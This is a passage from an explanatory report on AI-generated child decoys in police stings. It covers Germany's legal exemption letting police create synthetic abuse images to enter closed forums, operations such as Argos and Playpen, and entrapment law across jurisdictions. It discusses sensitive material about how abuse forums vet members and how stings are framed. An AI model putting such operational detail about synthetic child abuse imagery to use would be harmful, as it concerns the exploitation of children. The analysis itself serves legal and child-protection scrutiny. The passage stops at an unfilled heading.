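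Heather was supposed to test what the software does when a child joins, rather than how a suspect behaves toward one, as a sting does. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties* alleges that "Snap's algorithm serves up children to adult predators", and that a map feature lets those adults find them in person. The decoy evidence therefore supports the state's case only if the app itself connected Heather with the adults.

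Snap disputes this, saying the investigators sought out the offenders. If Snap is right, the investigators using the Heather persona proved only that such people have accounts, which nobody doubted. Snap's logs ought to settle the matter, since they should record whether each contact began with a suggestion, a search or a friend request.

Even if the state's version is correct, a single account can show only that the app can make such a match, not how often it does. Her username also combined "sexy" with her name and age, so it may have attracted people whom an ordinary teenager's account would not. A better test would use dozens of accounts with plain names, some with adult ages for comparison, and would not use any of them to search for people.

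Snap denies the allegations and claimed immunity under Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Anticipating this defence, the state targeted Snap's design and its statements about safety in the complaint, and argued that Snap could fix the problems without removing anyone's posts. A New Mexico judge refused to dismiss the suit in April 2025 (Hendricks, 2025, *New Mexico sues Snap Inc. over alleged child exploitation on Snapchat*), and the case moved on to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Courts generally assume that the alleged facts are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling did not endorse the state's account of Heather.

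The complaint quotes Snap employees discussing 10,000 user reports of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) a month by November 2022, and an account that stayed active after 75 reports against it, so the case doesn't depend on her either.

Company records mattered even more in New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Here too, investigators had posed as children on the platforms before the state sued in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The investigators' invented children could not add to that total because the judge had told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away had they known.

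The judge then had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Decoys had raised the question of whether Instagram recommends children to predators. On that question, New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies on testimony and Meta's internal research. According to a company document from June 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers. That figure covers the whole system, which a handful of fake accounts can't measure. Decoys can give a state grounds to investigate, but the stronger proof came from Meta's files.

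### Is an invented child better than a real photograph?

Protecting real children is a strong reason for police to use AI images as decoys. The Drug Enforcement Administration's fake Facebook page exposed photos of Sondra Arquiett's young son and niece to people she considered dangerous. A suspect can also keep a decoy's picture, trade it or turn it into an abuse image. If the picture shows a real child, the operation harms that child, and it is unfair to ask that of a child even if a parent consents. Felipe Rodriguez, a retired New York detective who teaches at John Jay College, said police "really don't want to use the picture of a kid".

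A common objection to police use of AI-generated images is that they still depend on real children. An image generator can draw a convincing 15-year-old only because it was trained on photographs of teenagers, and few of them or their parents can have agreed to help with police stings. Age-regression software has the same problem, since it also had to learn what young faces look like. This is a fair complaint about how companies build these models, but it gives police little reason to go back to real photographs. The developer has already used the training pictures, and generating one more portrait exposes none of the children in them, whereas a real photograph fully exposes the child it shows.

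A smaller risk, but one that falls on particular people, is that a generated face can resemble a real teenager by chance. Scott identified the Livonia suspect by searching for his face, and a suspect with access to a similar service could search for Caleb's face and find a boy who had nothing to do with the case. Police could reduce the risk by running that search themselves and discarding any portrait that closely matches a real person. None of the forces above has said publicly that it does this. When police use age regression to make a detective look 13, the child who most resembles the image may well be the detective's own.

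Police choices about framing raise a different objection. Heather's username is one example, and Hartford's advertisement, which set pictures of an apparent child beside a price list, is another. Detectives can reply that an advertisement has to look like the others on the site to attract the people they want, but every other visitor sees it too. Hundreds of people replied to Colorado's advertisements, and ten of those replies became cases. The other people who replied may have believed that a 14-year-old had been for sale in their area.

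Plain profiles also produce better evidence. Caleb's had a first name, a face and no sexual content, so all the sexual content came from the suspect. If police bring up sex first, a defence lawyer can more easily argue entrapment. Sweetie was clothed and waited for men to speak first, and her makers still drew 20,000 conversations.

### Private imitators

Europol complained in 2013 that a charity had done the work of the police. Anyone with a decent computer can now do the same. France 24's *Advanced deepfakes used by digital 'vigilantes' to catch online predators* (2026), broadcast on 15 May, reported on private predator hunters who use deepfakes to expose grooming.

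A French streamer used AI filters to look and sound like an adolescent girl, drew a 66-year-old former sports teacher into explicit conversations, and recorded and broadcast them. Police detained the man and opened an investigation into sexual propositions to a minor, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Minor Persona Used to Expose Suspected Pedophile in France* (2026), an entry in an incident database with AI-written summaries. None of the police forces above is known to have changed both an officer's face and voice.

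Civilians who hunt online predators do not need AI. In June 2026 a woman near Detroit posed as a 13-year-old and helped bring about the arrest of an emergency medical worker, TV20 Detroit reported in *Dearborn Heights man, an accused child predator, arrested with help of civilian*. She said older men had groomed her online when she was 13, and she posts videos of her encounters. But without AI, a hunter needs an adult who can pass for a child or a photograph of a real one. AI filters remove that need. They also avoid using a real child's photograph, so the best argument for police use of AI images applies to the hunters' images as well.

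Hegarty reads the Colorado unit's chats before anyone files charges, and police can seize a suspect's devices before he knows he is a suspect. A live broadcast, by contrast, warns him and anyone he shares images with while he still has the evidence. It also names him before anyone has checked whether he is the right man. Violence is a risk too. In the Netherlands, a man died hours after attackers beat him when he went to meet a supposed 15-year-old boy.

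Nearly half of the hunters' reports lead to no legal action, particularly because of the risks in their methods, according to Véronique Béchu, whose figure appears in e-Enfance's *La Voix du Nord tracks down child sex offenders online*. The French child protection charity urges people to report suspects to the authorities instead, so that investigators can gather evidence and find any real victims.

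## May police make or share synthetic child abuse images to enter closed forums?

The men who wrote to Sweetie and Caleb were looking for a child, but offenders who trade abuse images look for each other, often in closed forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides their location. Some of these forums admit only people who supply illegal images, so an officer who may not supply them cannot get in.

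German police may make and share synthetic child sexual abuse material to enter closed forums if a court agrees. Australian police have shared abuse images of real children. *Child sexual abuse in the digital era* (Witting, 2020) reports that police in most countries may do neither.

### What the entry test is for

As Witting explains, the test protects a forum because every member has committed a crime that the others could expose, so nobody can safely talk. It also keeps out police, because offenders know that most officers may not break the law even undercover. Some forums repeat the demand at regular intervals, so an officer who gets in with one image may need more to stay.

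Before 2020, German law let officials handle CSAM as part of their duties, for example by sending seized files to a forensic laboratory. Witting argues that this did not cover sharing it in a forum, because the people receiving the images there want them for sexual gratification, though at least one German legal scholar disagreed. The reasoning police use for drug stings did not apply either. In a sting, police plan to arrest the buyer before he can keep the drugs, but they lose control of an image as soon as they post it.

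### Germany's exemption

In June 2018, after Bavaria pressed for a change, the justice ministers of the German states decided to explore letting police use computer-generated images. Hesse's minister also wanted to allow real abuse images if the victim consented. Witting objects that a victim who later regrets consenting cannot get the image back, and that a child can't meaningfully consent. Waiting until the victim is an adult would leave police with old pictures that forum members have probably seen.

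Germany's parliament chose the narrower option in January 2020. Section 184b of the Criminal Code bans making and distributing CSAM, and the amendment lifted both bans for officers in a criminal investigation, on two conditions. First, the material must not show a real event or be made using a photograph or video of a child or teenager. Second, solving the case by other means, such as seizing computers, must be hopeless or much harder.

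The Bundestag legal affairs committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2020), explains that the first condition bars police from using collages or altered photographs of real children but allows drawings and images generated entirely by AI.

A new section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure added the safeguards. A court must approve each operation in writing and for a limited time, and the application must show that the officers are thoroughly prepared. In an emergency a prosecutor can approve the operation, but police must stop if the court has not agreed within three working days. The section does not require a judge to look at the images.

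All the parties on the committee backed this power, including those that did not vote for the whole bill. The liberal FDP had almost no objection to the synthetic images, but it opposed the bill because it also made it a crime to groom an adult mistaken for a child. Until then, grooming a police decoy did not count as the grooming offence in Germany. The FDP argued that contact with a police officer harms no child.

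### How often do German police use it?

Nobody has published a national figure for how often police use this power. Löw and Graupner (2020), in *Künstliche Kinderpornographie und Einsatz von Kinderpornographie als Druckmittel*, asked Bavaria's government whether its police used it and how many suspects it had produced. The interior ministry confirmed that police had used it since the law came into force in March 2020, but could not say how many operations or suspects there had been because it kept no statistics and could not search police and court databases for them automatically. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service did not use synthetic abuse images, which fits a law that covers only criminal investigations.

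Löw and Graupner, both members of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), also stated that North Rhine-Westphalia had recently begun using synthetic images, but they gave no source. Their claim is therefore weaker evidence than Bavaria's confirmation, which counts as reported use.

Arrest totals can't show whether the power worked. The number of CSAM suspects in Bavaria rose from 710 in 2016 to 1,573 in 2019, before the power existed, so a further rise after 2020 might have happened without it.

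In September 2026, AfD members of the federal parliament asked about results again, this time from the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). In *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked how often BKA investigators had worked undercover on foreign forums, dark-web markets and chat platforms from 2023 to 2025, how many offenders they had identified, and whether the BKA runs its own forums or takes over existing ones.

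Uses of section 110d should be easy to count, since each operation needs a written court decision. Without a count, parliament can't tell whether police use the power only as a last resort or whether it has led to any rescues.

### Running the forum instead

Police can avoid the entry test by arresting a forum's administrator and taking his place. Task Force Argos, a specialist Australian police unit, did this with Childs Play, then the largest forum of its kind, with more than a million registrations. The unit ran the site for 11 months before closing it in September 2017.

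To convince users that the administrator was still in charge, an investigator posted a message under his name in January 2017 with two abuse images of real children. Thousands of users kept sharing material while police ran the site, and some arranged to meet to abuse children. Australian law allowed the police to take part because it exempts participants in an approved "controlled operation" from prosecution for a range of offences, including distributing CSAM.

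The unit's commander, Jon Rouse, said the operation had led to "significant rescues of children globally". Witting notes that the numbers of children rescued and offenders convicted remain unknown. Those numbers matter more here than in other stings because the police knowingly spread pictures of identifiable victims who had no say in it.

The FBI did something similar for only about two weeks. In February 2015 it seized the server of Playpen, another dark-web forum, and kept the site running from a government facility in Virginia. With a judge's warrant, it sent software to visitors' computers that reported their real internet addresses. Users could still download abuse images of real children while the FBI ran the site. By May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 55 American children identified or rescued.

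The two operations show that controlling a forum can expose many offenders at once. They are poor evidence for the German method, because an officer who joins as an ordinary member can read what other members post but doesn't control the server. Germany's exemption wouldn't authorise what Argos did, because it doesn't cover images of real children.

### Synthetic images under American, British and EU law

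Some synthetic images are legal in the United States. A 1996 law banned pictures that appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because such pictures can be made without a real child and are not necessarily obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including drawn or computer-made ones. American law treats a work as obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious artistic, political or scientific value. Images altered to show an identifiable real child remain illegal under a separate rule.

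In 2024, prosecutors used the 2003 law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man they accused of making obscene images of minors with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, citing an earlier Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The judge let the production and distribution charges stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

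The appeal over private possession matters less to undercover police than it seems, because an officer who posts an image in a forum is distributing it. An image that is legal to distribute would also do little to gain an officer entry, since posting it would not incriminate whoever posted it. American law has no express exemption for undercover officers like Germany's. Federal agents rely instead on Justice Department guidelines that let senior officials approve acts that would otherwise be crimes.

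In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph (a "pseudo-photograph") the same as a real one. Someone accused of making an indecent image has a defence if they prove they needed to make it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A similar defence covers the intelligence services.

Unlike Germany's exemption, that defence requires no court approval beforehand and doesn't rule out using pictures of real children, but it is stricter in requiring an officer to prove necessity at trial. Parliament wrote it mainly for people who copy seized files, since courts count copying as making. It doesn't cover distribution, for which the officer would need to show a "legitimate reason". A court might accept infiltration as one, but officers would take a considerable risk by relying on that. In February 2025 the British government introduced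 a bill to ban AI tools designed to produce CSAM.

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise realistic images of children in sexually explicit conduct, even if no real child was involved. States may make an exception for people who produce such images only for their own private use. The directive's preamble accepts that authorities may possess child sexual abuse material to investigate crime, but leaves any police defence to national law. Germany could therefore create its exemption without breaking EU law, and other member states have no duty to copy it.

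### Is access worth the cost?

The case for the German power is that nobody inside a closed forum will report it. Mainstream American platforms do report their users, and in 2024 an American clearing house passed 205,728 reports to the BKA, which judged just over half relevant under German law. These reports give police far more leads than infiltration could, but forums built to keep police out send none, and their members may include people who are abusing children now.

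n-tv's *KI-Kinderpornografie* (2026) reports a warning from the justice ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg that AI-made abuse images are now hardly distinguishable from photographs. This weakens Witting's objection from 2020, which doubted that synthetic images would get police into forums because experienced members could probably tell them from real ones. Forum members also post AI images themselves. In a single month, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, counted more than 11,000 in one dark-web forum and classed almost 3,000 as illegal, according to heise's *Abuse images via AI*.

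If anyone can generate a convincing image, supplying one no longer shows that a newcomer is an offender, and administrators have reason to ask for something else. Germany's Greens warned in 2019 that forums would respond to the law by demanding videos or more brutal material. After hearing from investigators, they called the power acceptable, though they abstained on the bill. The Left party, which also abstained, said only practice would show whether the law had simply warned offenders. If the Greens' prediction came true, police would face pressure to make worse material, and other newcomers might be pushed into abusing a child to obtain it. No published evidence shows whether forums have changed their tests.

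The objection about demand draws on the reason countries ban synthetic images, which is that they may make abuse seem normal or lead viewers to seek out real material. Witting finds it hypocritical to treat the same picture as harmless when police send it. Stephan Thomae, an FDP politician, made the same point in The Next Web's *German investigators to use Deepfake images of child sexual abuse* (2021), saying that the aim should be to remove such material from the internet and "not to enrich it with computer-generated material".

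The Bundestag committee accepted that making and sharing synthetic images always carries some danger, and gave that as its reason for requiring a judge's consent. This is a better defence than calling the images harmless, and a few pictures add little to a forum that already holds thousands. Argos cannot use this defence, because the children in its images were real. Witting compares such operations to a German case in which a police chief had a kidnapper threatened with torture to find a missing boy. The courts convicted the police chief although he had meant to save the boy's life. The comparison is much stronger against Argos than against a synthetic image that shows no real child.

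Whether synthetic images involve real victims depends on the images used to build the generator. Researchers found 1,679 links to suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of image links used in training Stable Diffusion. The developer, Stability AI, replied that it had trained on a filtered part of the collection. The Next Web, citing the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, reported that German investigators wanted generators built from a database that included real abuse images.

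German law does not stop police from using an image generator trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The committee reasoned that training comes before production and that the training pictures form no part of the finished image. This is a defensible reading of the statute, but it is too confident about the technology, because image generators sometimes reproduce training pictures almost exactly. A survivor would also have good reason to feel used again if police trained a generator on images of her abuse, even if no trace of her appeared in the result. This is the biggest gap in the German safeguards, and parliament could close it by barring police from using any model trained on CSAM.

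A company that builds an image generator for the police might also face criminal liability. Germany's 2020 law exempts only officers working on a criminal investigation, and the committee's remark about training leaves unclear what a private supplier may hold or test. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) opens with the imagined arrest of an AI company's chief executive for facilitating CSAM.

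Images can also leak out of the forum and mislead other police. Markus Hartmann, a senior cybercrime prosecutor in North Rhine-Westphalia, worries that investigators will mistake AI images for evidence of new abuse and run short of staff. A police image that spreads from a German forum could send officers in another country looking for a child who does not exist. The Next Web could not establish whether German police had a way to tag and track their images. Police could reduce the risk by recording a digital fingerprint of each image and sharing it with foreign forces, which already use such fingerprints to recognise known CSAM. The 2020 law does not require this.

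Police could also act against the forums without entering them, by having the material deleted, but the record on this is poor. AfD members wrote in the preface to their questions in the Bundestag's *Fragen zum systematischen Suchen und Löschen von bereits bekannten Darstellungen sexualisierter Gewalt* (2026) that German authorities had not been systematically deleting abuse images they found on the dark web. Deletion would spare the victims in those images further exposure, and it needs no exemption from the criminal law. But it would not identify anyone, so it can't replace infiltration when a child is still being abused.

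## When does a synthetic persona make a prosecution fail?

German police need a judge's approval before they post a synthetic abuse image, but police who run decoys usually face a judge only after the arrest, when the defence argues entrapment. Entrapment means that the state caused a person to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. To decide whether this happened, some courts mainly ask whether the suspect was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the offence before the state contacted him, while others mainly ask whether the police had grounds to test him or pushed him too hard.

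The consequences of entrapment also differ between countries. Lord Nicholls compared them in *R v Looseley* (2001), the leading English case, decided by the House of Lords. American federal courts treat entrapment as a defence for the jury to decide. Canadian judges stop the prosecution, and judges in Australia and New Zealand can exclude the evidence. English judges can also stop the prosecution, although under a 1979 ruling they could treat entrapment only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

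### Predisposition in American federal courts

In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were seeking treatment for addiction. The informer said he was suffering and repeatedly asked for drugs until Sherman found him some. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, and Chief Justice Earl Warren distinguished between "the trap for the unwary innocent and the trap for the unwary criminal".

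*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) established that prosecutors must prove a suspect was predisposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought magazines with pictures of nude boys while they were still legal. For 26 months, agents wrote to him as invented organisations and an invented pen pal, until he ordered an illegal magazine. The prosecution failed because, after this long correspondence from synthetic personas on paper, the court ruled that prosecutors had not proved he was predisposed before it began.

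Most defendants in online stings do worse, because agreeing quickly counts as evidence of predisposition. In *United States v. Espinoza, Jr* (2025), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, an officer's dating profile gave her age as 56. After Jose Luis Espinoza wrote to her, she sent him an age-regressed photo and said she was almost 14. He made the conversation more sexual, started new chats over the next two days and suggested meeting. The judges upheld his conviction because a jury could reasonably find him predisposed, so they did not need to decide whether the police had induced him.

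A suspect's hesitation helps an entrapment defence. Criminal Legal News describes an Illinois case in which a man called Anderson backed away and mentioned prison. The undercover agent replied that she understood, but added, "I was excited." Anderson later agreed to meet. The trial judge barred him from arguing entrapment, and the appeals court ruled that defendants may put the defence to the jury if there is some evidence that they were induced to commit the crime and were not predisposed to it.

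### Courts that judge the police

American states can set their own entrapment tests. The Michigan Supreme Court clarified Michigan's test in July in *People of the State of Michigan v Jayneel Ravindra Jade* (2026). A defendant can show either that police conduct could have led a hypothetical law-abiding person in his circumstances to commit the crime, or that the conduct was too reprehensible for a court to tolerate, whatever its effect on him. Judges look for warning signs such as appeals to sympathy, pressure, excessive payment and steps that raise the seriousness of the offence.

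Jade had answered an escort advertisement for a woman of 20. The decoy then said she was 15, and he replied that she had to be 16. She repeated that she was 15, they spoke by phone, and he went to the hotel. The justices did not decide whether he was entrapped. They sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly considered whether police had taken someone willing to commit a lesser offence, paying for sex with someone under 18, and led him to commit a more serious one.

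Justice Brian Zahra, who dissented in part, argued that telling a man that the woman he wants is a child makes the offer less attractive, and so cannot induce him. This is persuasive on inducement, but it leaves open why the police kept going after he had named a limit, so Zahra also wanted the trial judge to reconsider whether their conduct was reprehensible.

The Michigan Court of Appeals decided *People of the State of Michigan v Aaron James Nowicki* (2026) two weeks later. An officer had created a profile on Grindr, a dating app for gay men, that listed an age of 18 and showed a 20-year-old colleague with a camera flash hiding his face. Nowicki wrote first. The decoy hinted that he was young and then sent the message "15". A jury convicted Nowicki, but the appeals judges reversed the verdict because his lawyer had never raised entrapment. They held that the defence had a reasonable chance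 of succeeding under both of Michigan's tests for entrapment, and left the trial court to decide whether entrapment had occurred.

An age-regressed photo might have helped the police here. The judges objected that hiding the face removed a visual clue to the decoy's age, and that an unclear "15" could lead a law-abiding person to commit a crime unknowingly. A photo that clearly showed a child, along with a plain statement of age, would answer both objections, but not the judges' further objection that police had no reason to expect Grindr users to want minors.

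English courts use a looser comparison. The Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* summarises the *Looseley* ruling as allowing officers to present an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit an offence. In that case an officer contacted a man, agreed a price and bought heroin from him three times, and the conviction stood. In a second case heard with it, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and then asked him for heroin. The Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution because the officers had offered favours that an ordinary drug buyer would not.

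The European Court of Human Rights starts from the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin, and he did. The court found a violation because the police had no good reason to suspect him and had gone beyond essentially passive investigation. *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) set out a procedure for such cases. The court first asks whether the police joined a crime already under way or started one. If the case file does not settle that, it checks whether the national courts examined the complaint properly. Prosecutors must prove there was no incitement unless the defendant's claim is wholly improbable.

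### Canada's demand for suspicion

Canadian law is the strictest about what police must suspect before they offer someone the chance to commit a crime. In *R. v. Mack* (1988), a police informer had pressed a former drug user for six months to supply drugs. The Supreme Court held that police entrap someone if they offer that chance without reasonable suspicion, or if they induce the crime, even with reasonable suspicion. The suspicion can be about the person, or about a particular kind of crime happening in a particular place, in which case police may test anyone there.

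*R. v. Ahmad* (2020) applied this rule to phone numbers that tipsters had linked to drug dealing. The tips alone were too weak to justify suspicion, but an officer could form a suspicion during the call if he did so before offering to buy. A chatbot may therefore talk to a stranger, but it must not make any offer until his replies justify suspicion.

In *R. v. Ramelson* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a police sting that used fake escort advertisements on the website Backpage. Police in York, near Toronto, posted advertisements that listed an age of 18 but hinted at someone younger. Once a man had agreed to a deal, the officer posing as the sex worker said she was a minor. The operation led to 104 arrests in 20 days online. The court upheld it because police suspected a narrow type of advertisement, for the youngest sex workers, and had copied that type. *Online Entrapment* (Gorman,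 2023) notes that the court decided three other entrapment appeals from online stings the same day.

The decoy in Corey Ramelson's case said she was 14, which exposed him to charges for more serious offences than the police had grounds to suspect. The Canadian judges accepted this because the offences were related and not out of proportion to each other. Michigan's justices had doubts about a very similar switch in Jade's case, so a script approved by one court may fail in another.

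| Court | Decoy that waits for contact | Persona that writes first |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | The suspect's own approach and quick agreement suggest predisposition | Months of persuasion may defeat the case, but a quick yes still hurts the suspect |
| Michigan | At risk if police wait on a lawful site and then introduce the crime | Higher risk, since pressure and targeting also count against police |
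| England | Usually acceptable if it behaves as a real user of the site would | Acceptable with good grounds, doubtful as a random test |
| Canada | Lawful where police suspect that kind of crime in that part of the site | Lawful to chat, unlawful to offer a crime before suspicion exists |
| European Court of Human Rights | Normally passive enough | Likely violation without earlier grounds to suspect the person |

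Waiting for the suspect to make the first approach is safer under every test, but it does not by itself protect police. Pumphrey Law's *North Florida's Highest Court Grants Pretrial Motion to Dismiss Felony Charge* describes a 2013 Florida case in which a man named Gennette answered a police advertisement from a supposed 19-year-old looking for a "hot night" with her sister. The advertisement did not give the sister's age or suggest anything illegal, and the court dismissed the charge for entrapment. In California, by contrast, the Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 55*, a guide for prosecutors, advises that it does not matter who made the first approach.

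Courts mostly don't apply these tests to private predator hunters. *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process*, by the London barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, explains that English courts distinguish entrapment by members of the public from entrapment by the state. A 2018 judgment published by The National Archives concerns a man who argued that a private sting had entrapped him. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal revived it. The California guide adds that a private person can entrap only when acting as an agent of the police. A company that police pay to run personas, as Pinal County did with the maker of Overwatch, would probably count as an agent, so police probably could not avoid the defence by hiring a contractor.

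### Why it matters whom a bot contacts

The first message matters much more when software sends it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bot writes to 100,000 people, of whom 100 are predisposed to the crime. It draws incriminating replies from 90% of the predisposed people and 0.5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 predisposed people and about 500 others, so only about 15% of its suspects were ready to offend before it wrote to them.

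Now suppose a decoy waits, and 1,000 people approach it, of whom 200 are predisposed. At the same rates, it flags 180 of them and only 4 of the other 800, so about 98% of its suspects were predisposed. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but a larger share of the people it talked to here were predisposed. A tiny error rate applied to a huge number of people who aren't predisposed can produce more suspects than a high success rate applied to a few who are.

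In this example, prior suspicion would help police by narrowing the list. At these rates, about one person in 180 on the list would have to be predisposed for half of those flagged to be predisposed. For 95% of them to be, the proportion on the list would have to be about one in ten.

These figures all depend on the 0.5% rate, which nobody has measured. At 0.05%, the mass-messaging bot's share would rise from 15% to 64%. An insistent persona could also make things worse by raising the rate. The York police knew that their advertisements attracted men who wanted only adults, men who were open to minors and men who sought them out, but they never tracked the replies, so the rate can't be calculated from the 104 arrests.

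A prosecutor could reply that the 500 are dangerous anyway, because each agreed to a crime. Some probably are, but real children seldom send sexual offers to thousands of strangers, so many of the 500 might never have faced that choice. The American federal test and the Canadian one differ mainly on whether the state should go looking for such people.

The federal test works poorly for the invented bot because a jury sees one conversation at a time, and a man from the 500 who agreed quickly would look the same as a man from the 90. Judges could tell them apart only if they knew how many people had received the message and how many had ignored it. Under the Canadian test, the bot's offers would be unlawful from the start unless police suspected each recipient or the place where they found that person.

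### When the child does not exist

A defendant who was not entrapped can still argue that there was no victim. In many countries this argument fails because courts judge an attempt on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. A man who tries to meet a 13-year-old for sex commits an attempt even if the "child" is a detective. Espinoza was convicted of attempted enticement. In Canada, the offence itself covers people the defendant believes to be underage, and Ramelson was charged with communicating with someone he believed to be under 16.

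Even when a conviction stands, the use of a fictional victim can affect the sentence. Montana's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had chatted with a deputy posing as a 14-year-old girl, according to Justia's *State v. Hantz*. In 2025, the court ruled that the state's mandatory minimum sentences based on a victim's age apply only when the victim was a real child, according to Casemine's *Schultz and the “Fictional Victim” Rule*.

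Terre des Hommes, the Dutch charity behind the virtual girl Sweetie, commissioned Leiden and Tilburg universities to compare the law in 19 countries. According to Leiden University's *Use of virtual girl 'Sweetie' to fight child abuse problematic*, a conviction was much less likely in the Netherlands than in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia. This was because Dutch grooming law required a real minor.

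The Netherlands closed that gap in March 2019 with new wording that covers someone who poses as a minor, including by using a virtual creation. Bart Schermer, one of the researchers, had warned that a change confined to grooming would leave other offences untouched, and that a suspect who lets a decoy lure him may not have the intentions police assume.

In *Sweetie 2.0*, the 2019 book that came out of the research, van der Hof, Georgieva and colleagues ask whether sexual contact with a virtual child is a crime, and whether a chatbot that tracks offenders amounts to entrapment. The Dutch wording raises a smaller question because it refers to "someone" who poses as a child. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody was posing when software wrote every message. The obvious answer is that the officer who set up the persona was posing through it, but no Dutch court is known to have decided the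 point.

The charity soon tried its own decoys under the new law. It placed advertisements from a girl who revealed that she was under age, and gave police the details of five men who still wanted to go ahead. DutchNews.nl's *Terre des Hommes paedophile entrapment ads ‘not a good idea’* reports that police warned the results might not always be admissible, and that prosecutors objected that the charity was doing police work.

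AI also makes it more plausible for a defendant to use an old defence, that he did not believe he was talking to a child. Attempt depends on what the defendant believed, so the defence applies if he thought he was chatting with a bot. Jade had searched for the decoy's phone number and found a 34-year-old woman, and Ramelson remarked that the girls in the photos looked older. As more people use role-playing chatbots, more defendants will be able to say they thought the exchange was a game. That claim is much weaker if the defendant travelled to a meeting, for example by driving two hours to a hotel.

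### Has any court ruled on an AI decoy?

No court is known to have decided whether an AI-made face or AI-written messages change the result of an entrapment claim. The Fifth Circuit's decision in Espinoza's case comes closest among finished cases. Its facts match the Snyder sting so closely that the case almost certainly arose from that sting. But Espinoza did not challenge the age-regressed photo, and the opinion mentions it only in passing and never mentions AI.

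The Montana Supreme Court heard arguments in a more direct test in June 2026. Citizen Portal's *Justices question police tactics and 'outrageous government conduct' in online sting* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, describes an assistant police chief who posted a photo, made to look younger with AI, on a hookup app and then moved the conversation to text messages. The defence argued that police had engineered the crime, and also complained about officers with long guns and overtime pay that rewarded such stings. The state replied that the defendant had sent most of the messages. No decision has become public. The photo is one of several complaints, so a ruling for the defendant might have little to do with AI.

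Both cases involve a picture, which is the easiest AI element to defend. Felipe Rodriguez, the retired New York detective, predicted in *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* that defence lawyers would tell juries, "this picture isn't even real." But judges have accepted far bigger lies from undercover officers, and a false picture is no more deceptive than a false age. A picture causes trouble mainly if it looks older than the age the officer typed, because that supports a claim that the suspect did not believe the stated age.

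### Logs, witnesses and model errors

Courts will have more trouble with a persona that writes its own messages, and many of those cases will depend on the quality of the records. Poor records have already been a problem in stings run by people. No one recorded the phone call between Jade and the decoy, who barely remembered it by the time of the hearing. In Nowicki's case, police did not keep the phone they had used to create the profile. Records of a chatbot's conversations can easily be better, since software can save every message with the time it was sent.

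A complete log has to record how many people police contacted, and how, as well as the suspect's conversation. The Canadian judges in Ramelson's case warned that missing data about these contacts could be unfair to a defendant who has to prove entrapment, but they also warned against keeping too much information about people who did nothing wrong. A sensible compromise would be to keep full conversations for suspects and only counts for everyone else. Those counts would be enough for a judge to tell whether a case looks more like the invented bot or the invented decoy.

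Defence lawyers will also need to know who wrote each line. If police describe a chatbot's messages as an officer's, the court will judge the wrong conduct, and a conviction may be overturned when this is discovered. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence, which would include instructions for a persona to keep pressing after a refusal. If an officer approves AI drafts for a persona, the record should show which drafts the officer changed or rejected.

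In an ordinary sting, the defence can ask the detective why she wrote a particular sentence, but a chatbot cannot testify. An officer or an employee of the vendor can explain the instructions, confirm that the log is complete and describe how the software picked its targets, but can only guess why the model produced particular words. This matters less for inducement, because judges can read what the persona wrote and consider its likely effect. It matters more for suspicion, because if the software chose whom to contact and no witness can explain why, police will struggle to prove, in Canada or before the European court, that they had grounds for suspicion.

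Model errors could produce several of Michigan's warning signs without any officer intending them. A persona might plead loneliness, offer too much, raise a sexual subject first or return to a man who had said no. It might give two different ages in one week, or state an age as vaguely as the decoy who wrote "15". A detective's badly worded message usually damages one case, but a flaw in a persona's instructions can affect every conversation it holds, so one successful defence could reopen dozens of convictions.

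The same repetition could help the defence. Michigan judges have to imagine how police conduct would affect a hypothetical law-abiding person. With a chatbot, an expert could run the persona hundreds of times against scripted users who hesitate or refuse, and count how often it keeps pushing. This works only if police have kept the exact model version, instructions and settings they used. Vendors replace models often, and a trial may come a year or more after the chat, so police would have to save all three before the chat begins.

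## Which democracies have used AI in covert influence operations?

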